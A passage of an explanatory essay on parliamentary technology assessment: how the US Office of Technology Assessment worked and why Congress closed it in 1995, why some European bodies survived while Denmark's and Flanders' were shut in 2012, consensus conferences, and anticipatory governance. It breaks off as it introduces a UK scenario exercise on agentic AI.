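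Once the board approved a study, OTA appointed an advisory panel. For the drug study it chose economists, activists, drug company officials, liberals and conservatives. Panels met two or three times to suggest approaches, point out missing evidence and criticise drafts. OTA didn't ask members to agree because, as Blair explained, Congress probably wouldn't have needed the study if the experts had been able to agree.

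A project team then gathered evidence, held workshops and hired contractors for particular analyses. The Act barred OTA from running laboratories, so it mostly judged other people's research. The team wrote a draft, sometimes sent it to as many as a hundred outside reviewers, revised it and passed it to the director and then the board. After the report's release, staff briefed committees and testified at hearings. They also wrote one-page summaries for members.

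The drug study, published in 1993, took neither side, but it found that federal health laboratories had no mechanism to protect the public's investment in discovering drugs. This gave Congress a specific problem to fix. A typical assessment took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000, not counting overheads.

Unlike OTA, the National Academies, a group of private scientific institutions that also advise the government, appoint a committee of volunteer experts who write the report themselves and normally have to agree on what to recommend. Blair, who had moved to the Academies, said in his testimony *Science and Technology Advice to Congress* (2006) that OTA gave up the authority of eminent experts by having staff write its reports. In return, it could study questions on which the experts would never have agreed. After a blackout, for example, the Academies could recommend ways to make the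 power grid more reliable, while OTA could compare a centrally controlled grid with a deregulated one and explain who would gain and lose from each.

### Options without recommendations

OTA's reports set out several policies and their likely consequences, and left the choice to Congress. Not making recommendations was mainly a custom, which OTA kept because it was useful. The Act did not ban them, although Blair testified that the law did, and press reports at the time of the closure said much the same. The Act told OTA to identify effects, compare alternatives and present its findings. Its rules on recommendations concern the board, which needed a majority to issue one, and the advisory council, which could make them to the board. One of the bill's supporters had told the House in 1972 that OTA would not make recommendations. Blair also recalled that OTA made some in its first assessment,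 and concluded that this had been a mistake.

Not telling members of Congress what to do helped OTA survive. John Gibbons, a physicist who directed OTA from 1979 to 1993, said in Physics Today's *Legislation to revive OTA focuses on science advice to Congress* that Congress would have shot the office down if it had. The practice was also an honest way to divide the work between experts and Congress. Experts can estimate how many jobs a rule on air pollution will eliminate and how many illnesses it will prevent, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how many lost jobs are acceptable to prevent an illness.

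One leading congressman complained about this custom to the *New York Times*, saying he needed clear strategic advice and got a list of options. The policy scholar Richard Sclove objected, more seriously, that OTA gave a misleading impression of objectivity. Somebody has to decide which options to list and which effects to count, and those decisions depend partly on values. A broad panel can catch some omissions, but only if somebody on it cares about what is missing.

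OTA's reports could influence policy even when they made no recommendation. In 1983 a committee asked OTA to review the evidence on lie detectors. OTA didn't recommend a policy, but it found no scientific support for using them to screen employees, which left little argument for the practice. In 1988 Congress strictly limited employers' use of lie detectors, and according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a history of OTA, it relied heavily on those findings.

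### Electricity and clean air

In the 1980s a few American power companies wanted more competition in electricity, but many others told Congress that it would make the system break down. Blair, who ran OTA's energy programme, describes the resulting study in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*. OTA concluded that competition was technically possible if the government introduced it carefully. The study was especially useful to John Dingell, a senior House Democrat whom the power companies had been lobbying hard, because it separated the question of whether competition could work technically from the companies' commercial dispute. Competition also required more transmission lines, so OTA did follow-up work on their electromagnetic fields.

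Blair, who is not a neutral judge of his own programme, says that the industry then changed much as OTA had said it could. His account supports the technical finding but doesn't show that the study caused the change.

After OTA published its first assessment on the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, committee staff from both sides came back with questions about particular proposals, such as how a clause in a bill would affect a given state. OTA had already done much of the modelling, so it could answer while members were still negotiating. People who complained about slow reports sometimes overlooked that the long study had also given Congress a team that knew the subject and could answer later questions quickly.

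It is hard to say how much OTA's work was worth. In 1995 Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, told the Senate that an OTA study of computer purchases had saved $368 million, and that its warnings about a government synthetic fuel programme had helped to save $60 billion. Graves and Schuman (2020) note in *Science, Technology, and Democracy* that $60 billion would have funded OTA for several thousand years. But falling oil prices had also greatly weakened the case for synthetic fuel, so it makes little sense to credit OTA with the whole amount. The computer claim is easier to believe because OTA had examined a specific purchase.

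### Russell Peterson's list

The electricity study was partly an exercise in foresight. OTA and its board saw that the industry was in trouble and began work before Congress had to decide. An earlier director had tried and failed to make foresight OTA's main work.

Russell Peterson, a chemist and former Republican governor of Delaware, took over OTA in 1978 after a bitter dispute over staffing. Board members had been placing their own aides on OTA's staff, and several people accused Kennedy of trying to control the office. Peterson ended the practice. When a senator threatened to halve the budget, Peterson replied that he would rather have half the money and a credible organisation. Blair later said that keeping OTA's staff separate from members' offices was crucial to its reputation.

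Peterson then drew up a list of priorities with advice from more than 5,000 outsiders. It included long-range studies of water, food, disease prevention and education, the sort of work Daddario had first imagined. The advisory council was delighted with the list, but the board was not. Many board members also chaired committees, and according to Blair, they realised that every study from Peterson's list would use money and staff that could have gone to a study they had asked for. Peterson left in early 1979, after less than a year and a half.

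Peterson gave a more personal explanation. He said that Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, objected to a proposed study of population growth that mentioned contraception, and then accused him of waste and ethical lapses. Both accounts may be true. A quarrel with one senator can drive out a director, and the chairs would have objected whoever held the job. Peterson was a committed environmentalist, and his own deputy thought that his advocacy interfered with the analysis. A less partisan director might have made more progress with the list, but he would still have had to ask powerful people to give up things they wanted now for the sake of what a later Congress might need.

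Gibbons succeeded Peterson and settled for a compromise. He asked the committees each year what they expected to need, and used the advisory council to help OTA prepare for it. This worked well when a committee could foresee a problem, but much less well for dangers nobody had thought of, because no committee would know to request a study of them.

### The missile defence reports

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. OTA first responded in April 1984 with a background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist on contract who later became secretary of defence. Carter considered only whether the technology would work. He called the chance that it would perform as advertised "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should count on it. The Pentagon and the White House objected strongly, and the administration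 accused OTA of exposing military secrets, a charge that Kunkle says did not hold up.

OTA published a fuller and more cautious report in 1985, but it gave little encouragement to supporters of the programme. The third report, in 1988, was about 900 pages long in its classified version. In it, OTA concluded that the defence might destroy at best a "modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. Democrats used the report to argue for cutting the programme. Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, said that OTA had been obsessed with proving Reagan wrong.

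The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in 1984 that at least one OTA division had put discrediting the missile defence programme ahead of balanced analysis. Experts from the missile defence office and a weapons laboratory also disputed the first paper's accuracy. Gibbons had three analysts check the paper, and they praised it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence from the start. Blair thinks the paper made a narrow technical judgement and got it right. A finding about physics is not partisan just because one party dislikes it, and the two longer reports also found serious problems.

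OTA did make one avoidable mistake. It produced Carter's paper without an advisory panel or the usual consultation with interested parties. That was quick, and the paper appeared while the debate was still fresh. But when Republicans attacked it, OTA couldn't point to a panel that included supporters of missile defence. In an ordinary study, OTA spent much of the time giving likely critics a chance to object before publication.

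### How Congress closed it

In November 1994 the Republicans won control of both houses of Congress, the House for the first time in forty years. Their campaign platform, the Contract with America, promised to cut committee staff by a third. The new leaders proposed to abolish OTA to show that they would cut Congress's own spending before anyone else's.

Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, tried to save OTA's work by moving it to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) with a smaller budget. According to a Senate committee's report, the House adopted an amendment to do this, but the committee rejected the idea because it thought the merger would damage CRS. James Billington, head of the Library of Congress, which includes CRS, also fought the plan. Shortly before OTA closed on 29 September 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) described the remaining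 staff packing boxes and hurrying to finish 60 to 65 reports, more than in a normal year.

People have offered at least six explanations for the closure, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Symbolism** is the best-supported explanation for the closure. At a hearing in April 1995, David Mason of the Heritage Foundation testified that OTA did "good work and useful work" and could even be a model for other agencies. He still wanted Congress to abolish it, because giving up an agency of its own would give Republicans the moral authority to make deep cuts elsewhere. His testimony makes it hard to argue that poor performance was the real reason. Graves and Schuman also rank symbolism well above the other motives. OTA suited the purpose because it was small. Closing it saved about 1 per cent of the congressional budget, but supporters of the cuts could say that they had eliminated an entire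 agency.

The leadership wanted to close something for symbolic reasons, and it was able to close OTA partly because the office lacked supporters. Only committee chairs, the board and the director could start a study, so most members of Congress had never asked for one. As Gibbons said, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Some Republicans did defend OTA, including Grassley, Houghton and Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, but Grassley and Houghton sat on its board and Stevens had done so for years, so they knew the office from the inside, as most of their colleagues did not.

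Turnover made this weakness worse. Many members were new in 1995 and had barely heard of OTA, and many of the Democratic chairs who had relied on it lost their positions. The House had not appointed its half of the board for the new Congress. But turnover can't be the whole explanation, because a handful of conservatives had tried to end OTA's funding in 1993, when Democrats controlled both houses. Not every experienced member defended OTA, either. Harry Reid, a Democratic senator from Nevada, called it a luxury that Congress could no longer afford.

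**Slowness** was a real fault. A Congress lasts two years, so a study that took 18 to 24 months could easily miss the debate for which a committee had requested it. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that reports often arrived after Congress had made its decision, and Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, admitted that this sometimes happened. OTA's defenders reply that it gave briefings and interim results along the way, and that many of the problems it studied developed slowly, which one former employee compared to termites in the basement. Slowness lost OTA supporters, but it probably wasn't the deciding reason for the closure, because Congress continued to use the National Academies, whose studies took about 18 months on average and sometimes much longer.

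The weakest argument for closing OTA is that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the bill in the House, said that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the General Accounting Office (GAO) could do the same work. Both had science staff, so there was some overlap, and a Democratic senator had raised the same worry in 1979. But one CRS employee who had also worked at OTA recalled that CRS used to call anything that took two weeks a major project, while GAO mostly examined existing programmes. If congressional leaders had seriously expected the two agencies to take over OTA's work, they should have given them more staff. Instead, between 1994 and 1996 GAO lost about 20 per cent of its staff and CRS about 13 per cent.

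**Perceived bias** is the hardest to judge. Many Republicans remembered the missile defence reports and the row over Kennedy. According to The New Atlantis, leading Republicans thought OTA too liberal but rarely said so in public, so the scarcity of such statements doesn't prove that this motive was unimportant. Even if OTA's analysis was fair, Democrats had more say over what it analysed, because they had controlled the House throughout its existence and committee chairs requested most of the studies. Ripin and Fainberg, writing for the American Physical Society in 2001, mention complaints about this and about poor access for the minority party.

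The most likely explanation is that the leadership needed a symbolic cut, and OTA was the easiest to make because so few members would miss it. OTA was also easier to attack because it was slow and suspected of bias. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, reached much the same conclusion at the time. In an article quoted by the Center for Study of Responsive Law (2026), he wrote that OTA was small and "got lost in the dust" of the rush to shrink Congress.

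### Blair, Gibbons and Gingrich

Three people close to the closure explained it differently. Blair emphasises the missing supporters, the symbolism and the slow reports, and doesn't think the missile defence dispute was the main cause. Gibbons, who was angrier, in 1995 blamed an anti-scientific attitude among some members who did not want to look at issues factually. Ten years later he warned that a revived OTA would not be safe if its studies kept inconveniencing powerful interests. Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House during the closure, called OTA a bureaucracy of mostly liberal Democrats that often gave bad advice, and argued that members could talk to scientists themselves.

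All three had something to defend. Blair and Gibbons had spent much of their careers at OTA, and both imply that its work was sound. Gingrich had to justify closing it. Blair's account fits the evidence best, partly because it includes some of OTA's own faults. Gibbons's warning is plausible, but as an explanation of the 1995 closure it doesn't fit very well with Mason's testimony or with the fact that some Republicans fought for OTA. Blair says he now agrees with Gibbons about the present, because the parties are further apart than they were in 1995.

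Gingrich's second argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's politics, was that Congress didn't need to pay for an intermediary when a senator could call a Nobel laureate. Orrin Hatch did roughly this in 2001, when he had to decide about research on embryonic stem cells. He consulted a paediatrician he trusted and a cancer researcher, both at the University of Utah, and came out in favour. They may have advised him well, but another senator could have called two other scientists and heard the opposite, and neither senator would have had a good way to tell which advice was better. Blair compares OTA to a house inspector. Buyers can get plenty of information from the people who want to sell a house, but they still need someone with no stake in the sale to inspect it.

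### What OTA did well and what protected it

OTA did good work because it had expert staff, panels of people who disagreed, and thorough outside review, but its board and its political neutrality protected it. In the 1980s several of the most powerful committee chairs in Congress sat on the board. Blair recalled that when a government agency refused to hand over information, OTA could ask a board member for help, so it never had to use its power to demand documents. The board's even split between the parties and OTA's custom of not making recommendations gave both parties some reason to leave it alone.

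These safeguards protected OTA when a senator was angry or a report was unpopular, but they depended on who held power in Congress. When the chairs lost their posts in 1995, OTA's reputation among scientists did little to protect it, because scientists had no vote on its budget.

Some of OTA's strengths also made it vulnerable. Accepting requests only from committee chairs kept the studies serious and the workload manageable, but it left most of the 535 members of Congress with no reason to care about OTA. Avoiding controversy protected its reputation for neutrality, but Kunkle points out that an office that quietly supplies information on request starts to look like CRS, which leads people to ask why Congress needs both. Kunkle calls this a Catch-22, because a bolder OTA, with its own agenda and firm advice, would have been easier to tell apart from CRS but also much easier to attack. Blair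 more modestly suggests that a new OTA keep the long studies, add short answers on demand, and make its work much more accessible to ordinary members.

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so OTA still exists in law, with a board, an advisory council and a director's post that nobody fills. Several members have tried to revive it, and GAO has taken on some of its work. Congress could reopen the office without a new founding law, just by appointing a board and providing the money.

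## Why did some European assessment bodies last while others were closed?

Congress closed OTA in 1995, but most of the European bodies it inspired still operate. Members of the German parliament, the Bundestag, visited OTA in 1974, and Danish and Dutch politicians also used it as a model. Germany and the Netherlands still have their assessment bodies, as do Britain, France and the European Parliament. In the autumn of 2011, however, the parliaments of Denmark and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, decided within about a month of each other to stop funding theirs. Denmark's Board of Technology was admired around the world.

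Much of what is known about these bodies comes from *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012), a collection of country studies drawing on interviews and archives. People who worked for the bodies helped write several chapters, so the collection is more reliable on how the bodies worked than on how much good they did.

### Where the bodies sit, who pays and who chooses the topics

The German parliament buys its advice on technology under contract. Its members argued for about sixteen years over what kind of assessment body to create. Employers feared a bureaucracy that would hold back industry, while the Greens feared that politicians would use the body to win public acceptance for technologies without examining the dangers. The Greens and the Social Democrats each wanted 40 to 50 researchers. In 1989 the majority voted for a much smaller unit, which the Christian Democrats had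 proposed and the other parties could accept.

The following year the Bundestag signed a contract with a research centre in Karlsruhe, now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, to run the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB, or "the German office"). Around 2012 the office had eight scientists in Berlin and cost the Bundestag about €2 million a year. Every five years the Bundestag invites new bids for the contract. It decides what the office studies, but the office's director is responsible for the findings.

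Any committee or party group can propose a study. The rapporteurs, a small group with one member from each party, choose among the proposals by consensus. In the first three months of 2010, almost every committee sent them requests, 67 in total. The office combined what it could into 13 topics, but about half of the questions had to wait or go unanswered.

One study began in 2008, when four members of the internal affairs committee, each from a different party group, wanted to know how a long power cut would affect the country. The office started with a preliminary study because private companies owned most of the infrastructure and nobody knew what data they would share. It finished the final report in December 2010, and the Bundestag published it in April 2011, almost three years after commissioning it. The Bundestag prints such reports as official papers, so the relevant committees have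 to put them on their agendas, though sometimes the committees only record that they have received them.

Britain put its Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology inside parliament. The office started in 1989 on donations, because the government would not pay for it. Parliament took over the funding a few years later and made the office permanent in 2001. A board of MPs, members of the House of Lords and outside experts chooses the topics, and the staff mostly write briefings of about four pages.

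In France the politicians do the assessment themselves. A 1983 law created a joint office of deputies and senators, now 18 from each house, who take requests from committees and other groups of members. The office picks one or more of its members to hold hearings, visit sites and write the report. Those members can then defend their conclusions in the chamber, which no outside scientist can do, but they are busy and belong to parties. The European Parliament also puts members in charge, through a panel that chooses the topics, but it hires outside researchers for most of the studies.

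The Dutch body, the Rathenau Institute, is further from parliament. It started in 1986 as an office of at most five people within the Royal Academy of Arts and Sciences, because the Christian Democrats wanted it to be independent of both government and parliament. The government funds it through the academy, which must pass the money on, and the institute has its own board. Its job is to inform public debate as well as politicians.

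The Danish Board of Technology had a similar public role. Each year its governors chose four to seven new projects from 50 to 200 suggestions, which any citizen could send in. About half of its projects involved the public, and its best-known invention was the consensus conference.

### How a consensus conference works

In a consensus conference, a small group of ordinary citizens questions experts about a technology and then writes down what it thinks the country should do. The Danish board adapted the idea from American medical conferences, where panels of specialists tried to agree on the merits of a treatment, but it put laypeople on the panel instead. The first Danish conference, in 1987, covered gene technology in industry and agriculture.

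The board first chose a subject that politicians would soon have to decide on. It appointed a planning group of people with different views, who checked that the background material was fair. Then it looked for volunteers and picked around fifteen of different ages, occupations and regions, none of whom had a professional interest in the subject.

The panel spent two weekends learning the basics and deciding what questions to ask. Choosing the questions matters because whoever writes them largely determines what a discussion will be about. The organisers and the panel then chose the experts, making sure that some of them disagreed with one another.

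The conference itself lasted three or four days and was open to the press and the public. The experts first answered the panel's questions in short talks, and the panel then cross-examined them. The panel then withdrew to write its conclusions, often working late into the night, and tried to agree on as much as it could. On the last day, the panel read its conclusions aloud. The experts could correct factual mistakes but not change the panel's opinions. The board then sent the document to members of parliament.

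After the 1987 conference, the Danish parliament declined to fund gene technology in animals under a new national research programme. Supporters of consensus conferences often cite this as proof that the conferences work. The panel may well have influenced the decision, but parliament had already passed a strict law on gene technology in 1986, so many members probably needed little persuading.

In 2002, Flanders' assessment institute held Belgium's first consensus conference, on genetically modified food, and the Flemish parliament then passed a resolution that drew largely on the results. Such resolutions only advise the government, and even this degree of success was unusual. By the institute's own count, its 62 projects of all kinds led to six resolutions that explicitly followed its recommendations.

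The Dutch institute tried the method in 1993, on the genetic modification of animals, and used it several times afterwards. It concluded that hearing from citizens was not enough to change decisions, and that it also had to work directly with people in power. Paul Berckmans, who directed an older Flemish technology foundation, thought that laypeople "ask the right questions, even while they often cannot formulate the answers", which seems about right. A panel of fifteen volunteers can show which worries remain after two weekends of reading and a day of expert answers, but not what most voters think.

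### How Denmark closed its board

Sources give different dates for the start and end of the Danish board, mainly because it had several legal forms. Parliament passed a temporary law for it in 1985, and the board started work in 1986. An Act of 14 June 1995 made the board permanent, and the reorganised board replaced the old one on 31 July. The parties in parliament agreed in November 2011 to end its grant, but the board closed in 2012, when parliament repealed the Act. A private foundation took over its work on 20 June that year.

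The decision was part of a deal on the research budget. A newly elected centre-left government was negotiating an increase of one billion kroner, and the board's annual grant of about ten million kroner (some €1.3 million) went towards paying for it. The research spokespeople of all the parties agreed, although nobody had evaluated the board's work first.

The three parties in the new government were the ones whose members had led the campaign to create the board in the 1980s, so party hostility does not explain its closure well. A right-wing government had tried to close it in 2001, along with many other councils, but parliament kept it open with a smaller budget.

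Because a law had created the board, the government needed another law to close it and had to consult the public on the draft. Of the 111 replies, 100 criticised the closure and one supported it. The critics included universities, employers, trade unions and the Lord Mayor of Copenhagen. The journal *Nature* also published a highly critical editorial.

The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which links the assessment bodies, also protested. *Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Europe*, in which the member bodies describe themselves, dates the network's founding to 1990 and lists 14 full and four associate members in 2012. TAB (2026) now counts more than 20 cooperating institutions. A different member takes the presidency each year and hosts a conference for politicians and staff, and the staff also meet to compare methods. EPTA helps its members learn from each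 other, but it has no power over any parliament's budget.

In an open letter of 18 November, EPTA (2011) urged the Danish parliament to reconsider and called the board "a world class partner". One signatory was Robby Berloznik, the director of the Flemish institute, which his own parliament had decided to close twenty-five days earlier.

A second letter came from the Bundestag in December. In *Statement for the parliamentary hearing on the possible closure*, Burchardt, Feist and colleagues (2011) wrote as the chair of the committee in charge of the German office and its rapporteurs from every party group. They were sure that an evaluation would change the Danish parliament's mind. The Danish board had many supporters abroad, but it had no comparable supporters in Denmark who took part in the budget talks and regularly used its work.

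The protests led to a partial concession. The board asked the science minister for either a new budget from 2013 or permission to become a private foundation, and the minister agreed to the foundation. It received about €1 million to cover the change and its expected early losses, but it did not get its annual grant back.

### Why the Danish board was easy to cut

The Danish entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* puts much of the blame on "block politics". For about ten years, Danish parties had been divided into firm left and right camps that talked less to each other. A government that can pass its programme with its own bloc has less use for a neutral study that might help both sides agree. Over the last five of those years, parliament asked for far fewer hearings.

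Those hearings were the board's most direct way to influence a law. Each one brought politicians and experts together for a day, often between two readings of a bill, so members could use what they learned almost at once. With fewer hearings, fewer members saw the board at work. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the board itself, which blamed other people and gave no figures for the number of hearings.

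Some of the trouble came from the board's design, which let its staff take up a subject without asking parliament, a freedom they were proud of. The board's director, Lars Klüver, told an interviewer, "We don't always see parliament as the most important actor". He had good reasons, since local councils and companies also make important decisions about technology. But as a result, members of parliament had not asked for much of the work they were paying for.

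The 1995 Act had also weakened the board's link to parliament. Under the Danish constitution, parliament should not have institutions directly attached to it, so the Act connected the board to the science ministry for funding and administration. It also replaced the board's own parliamentary committee with a general committee on science. From then on, anyone who negotiated the research budget could trade the board's grant for something else.

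The board may also have lacked public support. *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies* reports Maja Horst's view that Danes came to take public debate about technology for granted once an official body was organising it. Many did not know that the board existed. Yet people had downloaded its most popular report, on open source software in government, nearly 500,000 times. A large readership evidently does not guarantee that people will defend an institution during budget talks.

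### What became of the Danish foundation

The foundation had to fund itself through contracts and grants, but outside clients had already provided about half of the board's income. It went on to run citizens' panels for the European Commission and projects for Danish authorities at every level. The Danish Board of Technology's *Merger of organisations* announced that the foundation would join with DeltagerDanmark ("ParticipationDenmark"), a group that works with local councils on climate policy. According to EPTA's *Denmark*, a page on the network's website, the foundation bought and merged with that group in 2023, and the combined organisation took the name Democracy X in 2024.

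The foundation expected to have 65 employees after the merger, whereas the old board had about fifteen permanent staff and some student assistants. It has done well as an organisation, but it is less clear that the Danish parliament has benefited. The Act that made advising parliament part of the board's job is no longer in force, and the foundation has been only an associate member of EPTA since 2017. It still works with Danish politicians, but it depends on clients who want particular projects, and they are unlikely to commission a study of a problem that no one has noticed yet.

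### How Flanders closed its institute

The Flemish parliament voted unanimously in 2000 to set up its technology assessment institute, later renamed the Institute Society and Technology. Its board had eight members of parliament, from all the parties, and eight experts. The institute had offices in the parliament building and a budget of about €1.5 million a year, which later fell to €1.3 million. Three independent academics evaluated it favourably after five years. They recommended closer ties with parliament, and the institute began to give committees short answers on request.

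In November 2010 the parliament's leadership set up an all-party working group to review three of the four bodies attached to parliament: the institute, the Flemish Peace Institute and the Children's Rights Commissariat. That month the institute held a technology festival in the parliament building. It had invited politicians to debate with the public, and the organisers expected them to welcome the publicity. Few took part, and fewer than five members came to watch any of it apart from the awards ceremony. The low turnout suggests that most members cared little about the institute, though there is no evidence that the festival led to the closure.

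The Green representative walked out of the working group in May 2011 and complained that the others had decided on closures too quickly. On 24 October the leadership accepted the group's conclusions with the approval of every party except the Greens, and the institute was to close by the end of 2012.

The official reason for the closure was that a parliament cannot finance research, and that "what can be done better elsewhere, should be done there". Universities are better equipped for research than a parliamentary office with a staff of eight, but the institute already paid outside researchers to do most of its studies. The parliament could have kept financing this work, as the Bundestag had been doing in much the same way for two decades.

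The argument also did not settle who would decide what the researchers studied. The parliament first planned to keep the advisory work under a committee of politicians and scientists, as in Catalonia, but dropped the plan within months. In July 2012 the Flemish government decided to move the research, and a large part of the budget, to the Flemish Institute for Technological Research, which develops technology for customers and has close links with industry and government. Staff of the parliamentary institute could move too. This could preserve some of the expertise, but the parliament gave up having its own adviser, which was the reason the parliamentary institute had been created.

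The two sister bodies survived the same review. *The Politics of Independence and Neutrality* (Van Oudheusden, 2013) examines why, using interviews with politicians, staff and journalists. The working group had met behind closed doors, and the press paid much more attention to the other two bodies. The paper also argues that the institute had avoided taking positions to look independent, and so never developed a critique of science policy or an answer to those who wanted to contain it.

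Newspaper readers can also understand the purpose of a children's rights office much more easily, so closing one looks like an attack on children, while closing a technology assessment institute looks like routine reorganisation. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the press coverage. The institute was cautious because it depended on parliament for nearly all its money and feared sudden closure. OTA had faced the same problem.

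The institute was also associated with particular political parties. Delvenne and colleagues point out that socialists and Greens had promoted technology assessment in Flanders from the start, and by 2011 both had lost influence. This association probably hurt the institute, but it can't fully explain the closure, because the socialists also approved it.

### Comparing the survivors with the closures

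The table sets out the five features that people most often mention when they explain why a body lasted.

| Body | Cross-party control | Main users | Budget line | Host | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (working) | One member per party, by consensus | Almost all committees | Parliament | Research institute | Long studies, up to three years; shorter ones added |
| Britain (working) | Members of both houses on the board | Both houses | Parliament | Parliament | Mostly short briefings |
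| France (working) | Members of both houses run it | Both houses | Parliament | Parliament | Long reports and short notes |
| European Parliament (working) | Panel of members | Committees and members | Parliament | Parliament | Varies with the contract |
| Netherlands (working) | No direct control; own board | Parliament, ministries, public | Government, earmarked | Royal academy | Long projects, two-page briefs |
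| Denmark (closed 2012) | No direct control after 1995 | Parliament, public, local councils | Science ministry | None | One-day hearings, projects of up to three years |
| Flanders (closed 2012) | All parties on the board | Parliament, public | Parliament | Parliament | Yearly programme, quick answers on request |

Speed explains very little about which bodies lasted. The German office took almost three years over the power cut study and survived, while the Danish and Flemish bodies both had quick services and were closed. Slow work may still reduce support for a body. The German office has recently added shorter studies to its longer ones. It completed six short studies and eight long ones in 2024 and 2025.

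The source of funding only partly explains which bodies lasted. Denmark's grant was easy to trade away because it was part of the research budget. But the Dutch institute has survived while also depending on government money, and the Flemish parliament closed a body that it funded itself. The Dutch institute's host, the Royal Academy, has a reputation of its own, which may have helped. Since 2004 the institute has also studied the Dutch research system for the science ministry, which gives the ministry a reason to keep it. The British and French offices, however, have lasted without an outside host.

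Cross-party control looks more promising, although the Flemish case shows that seats on a board are not enough. In Germany, each party has a say in choosing every topic and approving every report, so none has much reason to suspect that the office is working for its opponents. When the Social Democrats and Greens won a majority in 1998, they left the office as it was instead of pushing for the larger body they had wanted in the 1980s, because it was working for them too and they did not want to endanger the agreement behind it. The drawback is that the rapporteurs may avoid the most contentious subjects, which are sometimes the ones parliament most needs help with.

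The most convincing difference is that so many German members of parliament had requested studies. A committee that has waited two years for a study has a reason to keep the office open, and in 2010 almost every committee had a request pending. The Danish board chose its own subjects, and the Flemish institute consulted committees only after drafting its yearly programme. Both were on good terms with some members, but closing them would have cost few members a study they had fought for.

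### How much can seven cases show?

Seven bodies are too few to show why some lasted and others closed, especially when they differ in at least five ways. Ganzevles and van Est sort assessment bodies into five types, according to how far parliament, government, science and society take part in running them. They put OTA, which closed, in the same group as the German and British offices, which have lasted for more than thirty years. This suggests that the general type of body does not determine whether it lasts.

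The two European closures are not really independent evidence either, because they came within weeks of each other, when governments across Europe were short of money after the financial crisis. Chance also played a part. If the Danish negotiators had found ten million kroner elsewhere, Denmark's assessment body would be among the survivors in the table, with the same design.

A table like this also leaves out bodies that never opened. Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium, came close to creating one. Two ministers announced it in 2011, then disagreed for about two years over whether it should serve one regional parliament or two. Members drafted a decree, but parliament dissolved in the spring of 2014 before the committees could pass it. The plan failed even though several parties supported it, so cross-party support is not enough to start a body, even if it helps an existing one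 survive.

Survival is also a poor measure of influence. A staff member at the German office said of its reports that "there aren't any impacts like an earthquake". Members of the Bundestag used its 2003 nanotechnology study in motions, and several later said that it had inspired research programmes. But the chair of the responsible committee admitted that some excellent reports had no visible effect on parliament. The office's website had a record of more than 75,000 visitors in 2025, though the office cautions that download figures do not measure how closely people read a report.

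The Danish board may have had its greatest success only a few years before it closed. In 2004 energy companies told it that they could not plan for the long term without knowing what politicians wanted. The board brought together about twenty members of parliament from all the parties, held four public hearings, and had researchers build a model of the Danish energy system. The politicians asked for a scenario in which, by 2025, oil use would be half its 2003 level and carbon dioxide emissions half their 1990 level. According to the board, every party supported the result, and parliament drew on it when negotiating a national energy strategy in 2007.

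## How can institutions prepare for effects they cannot forecast?

Politicians from rival parties used the Danish energy scenario to agree on a future they wanted and work out what decisions it would require. The scenario was not a forecast of Denmark's oil use in 2025. Anticipatory governance applies a similar idea to new technologies. Its supporters think a society can prepare for a technology's effects without knowing what they will be.

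Anticipatory governance developed around nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at close to the scale of atoms. In 2003 the US Congress passed a law calling for research on how nanotechnology would affect society and for regular public input into decisions about it. The National Science Foundation then gave Arizona State University $6.2 million for a centre to do this work from 2005 to 2010. Guston (2010) describes the centre's approach in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* and stresses that anticipating differs from predicting. He traces "anticipation" to the Latin for taking something in beforehand, and connects it with "capacity". For example, a town that has cleared its drains is better able to cope with heavy rain, even if the forecast gets the day wrong.

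Anticipatory governance is also supposed to continue for as long as the technology keeps changing, and to involve engineers, city planners and ordinary citizens as well as a parliament's advisers. An assessment of the kind OTA produced, by contrast, usually ends with a report that describes the technology as it was when the staff finished writing.

### Foresight, engagement and integration

Foresight means describing several plausible futures so that people can discuss them. The Arizona centre wrote short scenes about future technologies for enhancing the human body, asked scientists in the field to remove technical mistakes, and distributed the scenes for discussion. It also held workshops for researchers, including one for a laboratory developing a tabletop device to detect signs of disease in blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appear. Guston reports that the researchers changed the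 focus of their work afterwards, but does not say what they changed or whether patients were likely to benefit.

Engagement means a two-way exchange between researchers and the public. In 2008 the centre ran a version of the Danish consensus conference in six places across the United States to discuss nanotechnology and human enhancement. Guston thinks it showed that ordinary people can judge a technology sensibly while it is still developing, but he accepts that critics had reasonable concerns about the online sessions and how much the organisers asked of participants. The centre also ran a monthly science café in Phoenix, which drew 40 to 50 people but gave the public little influence over laboratories.

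Integration means bringing social questions into technical work while engineers are still making choices. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) argued that an institution cannot build the three capacities separately. Guston's experience supports this argument. Citizens need scenarios of the future to discuss, the people who write those scenarios need engineers to tell them what is feasible, and engineers need to know what the public cares about.

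All this takes a lot of money over many years. When the Arizona centre received less than half of the roughly $13 million it had asked for, it dropped two of its four planned research themes, including environmental health and safety. Guston conceded in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) that the approach may not be a complete solution.

### The Information Commissioner's four futures

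The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, so it has to prepare for agents that read people's messages and bank records. The ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI* (2026) is a good example of a scenario exercise because it explains each step.

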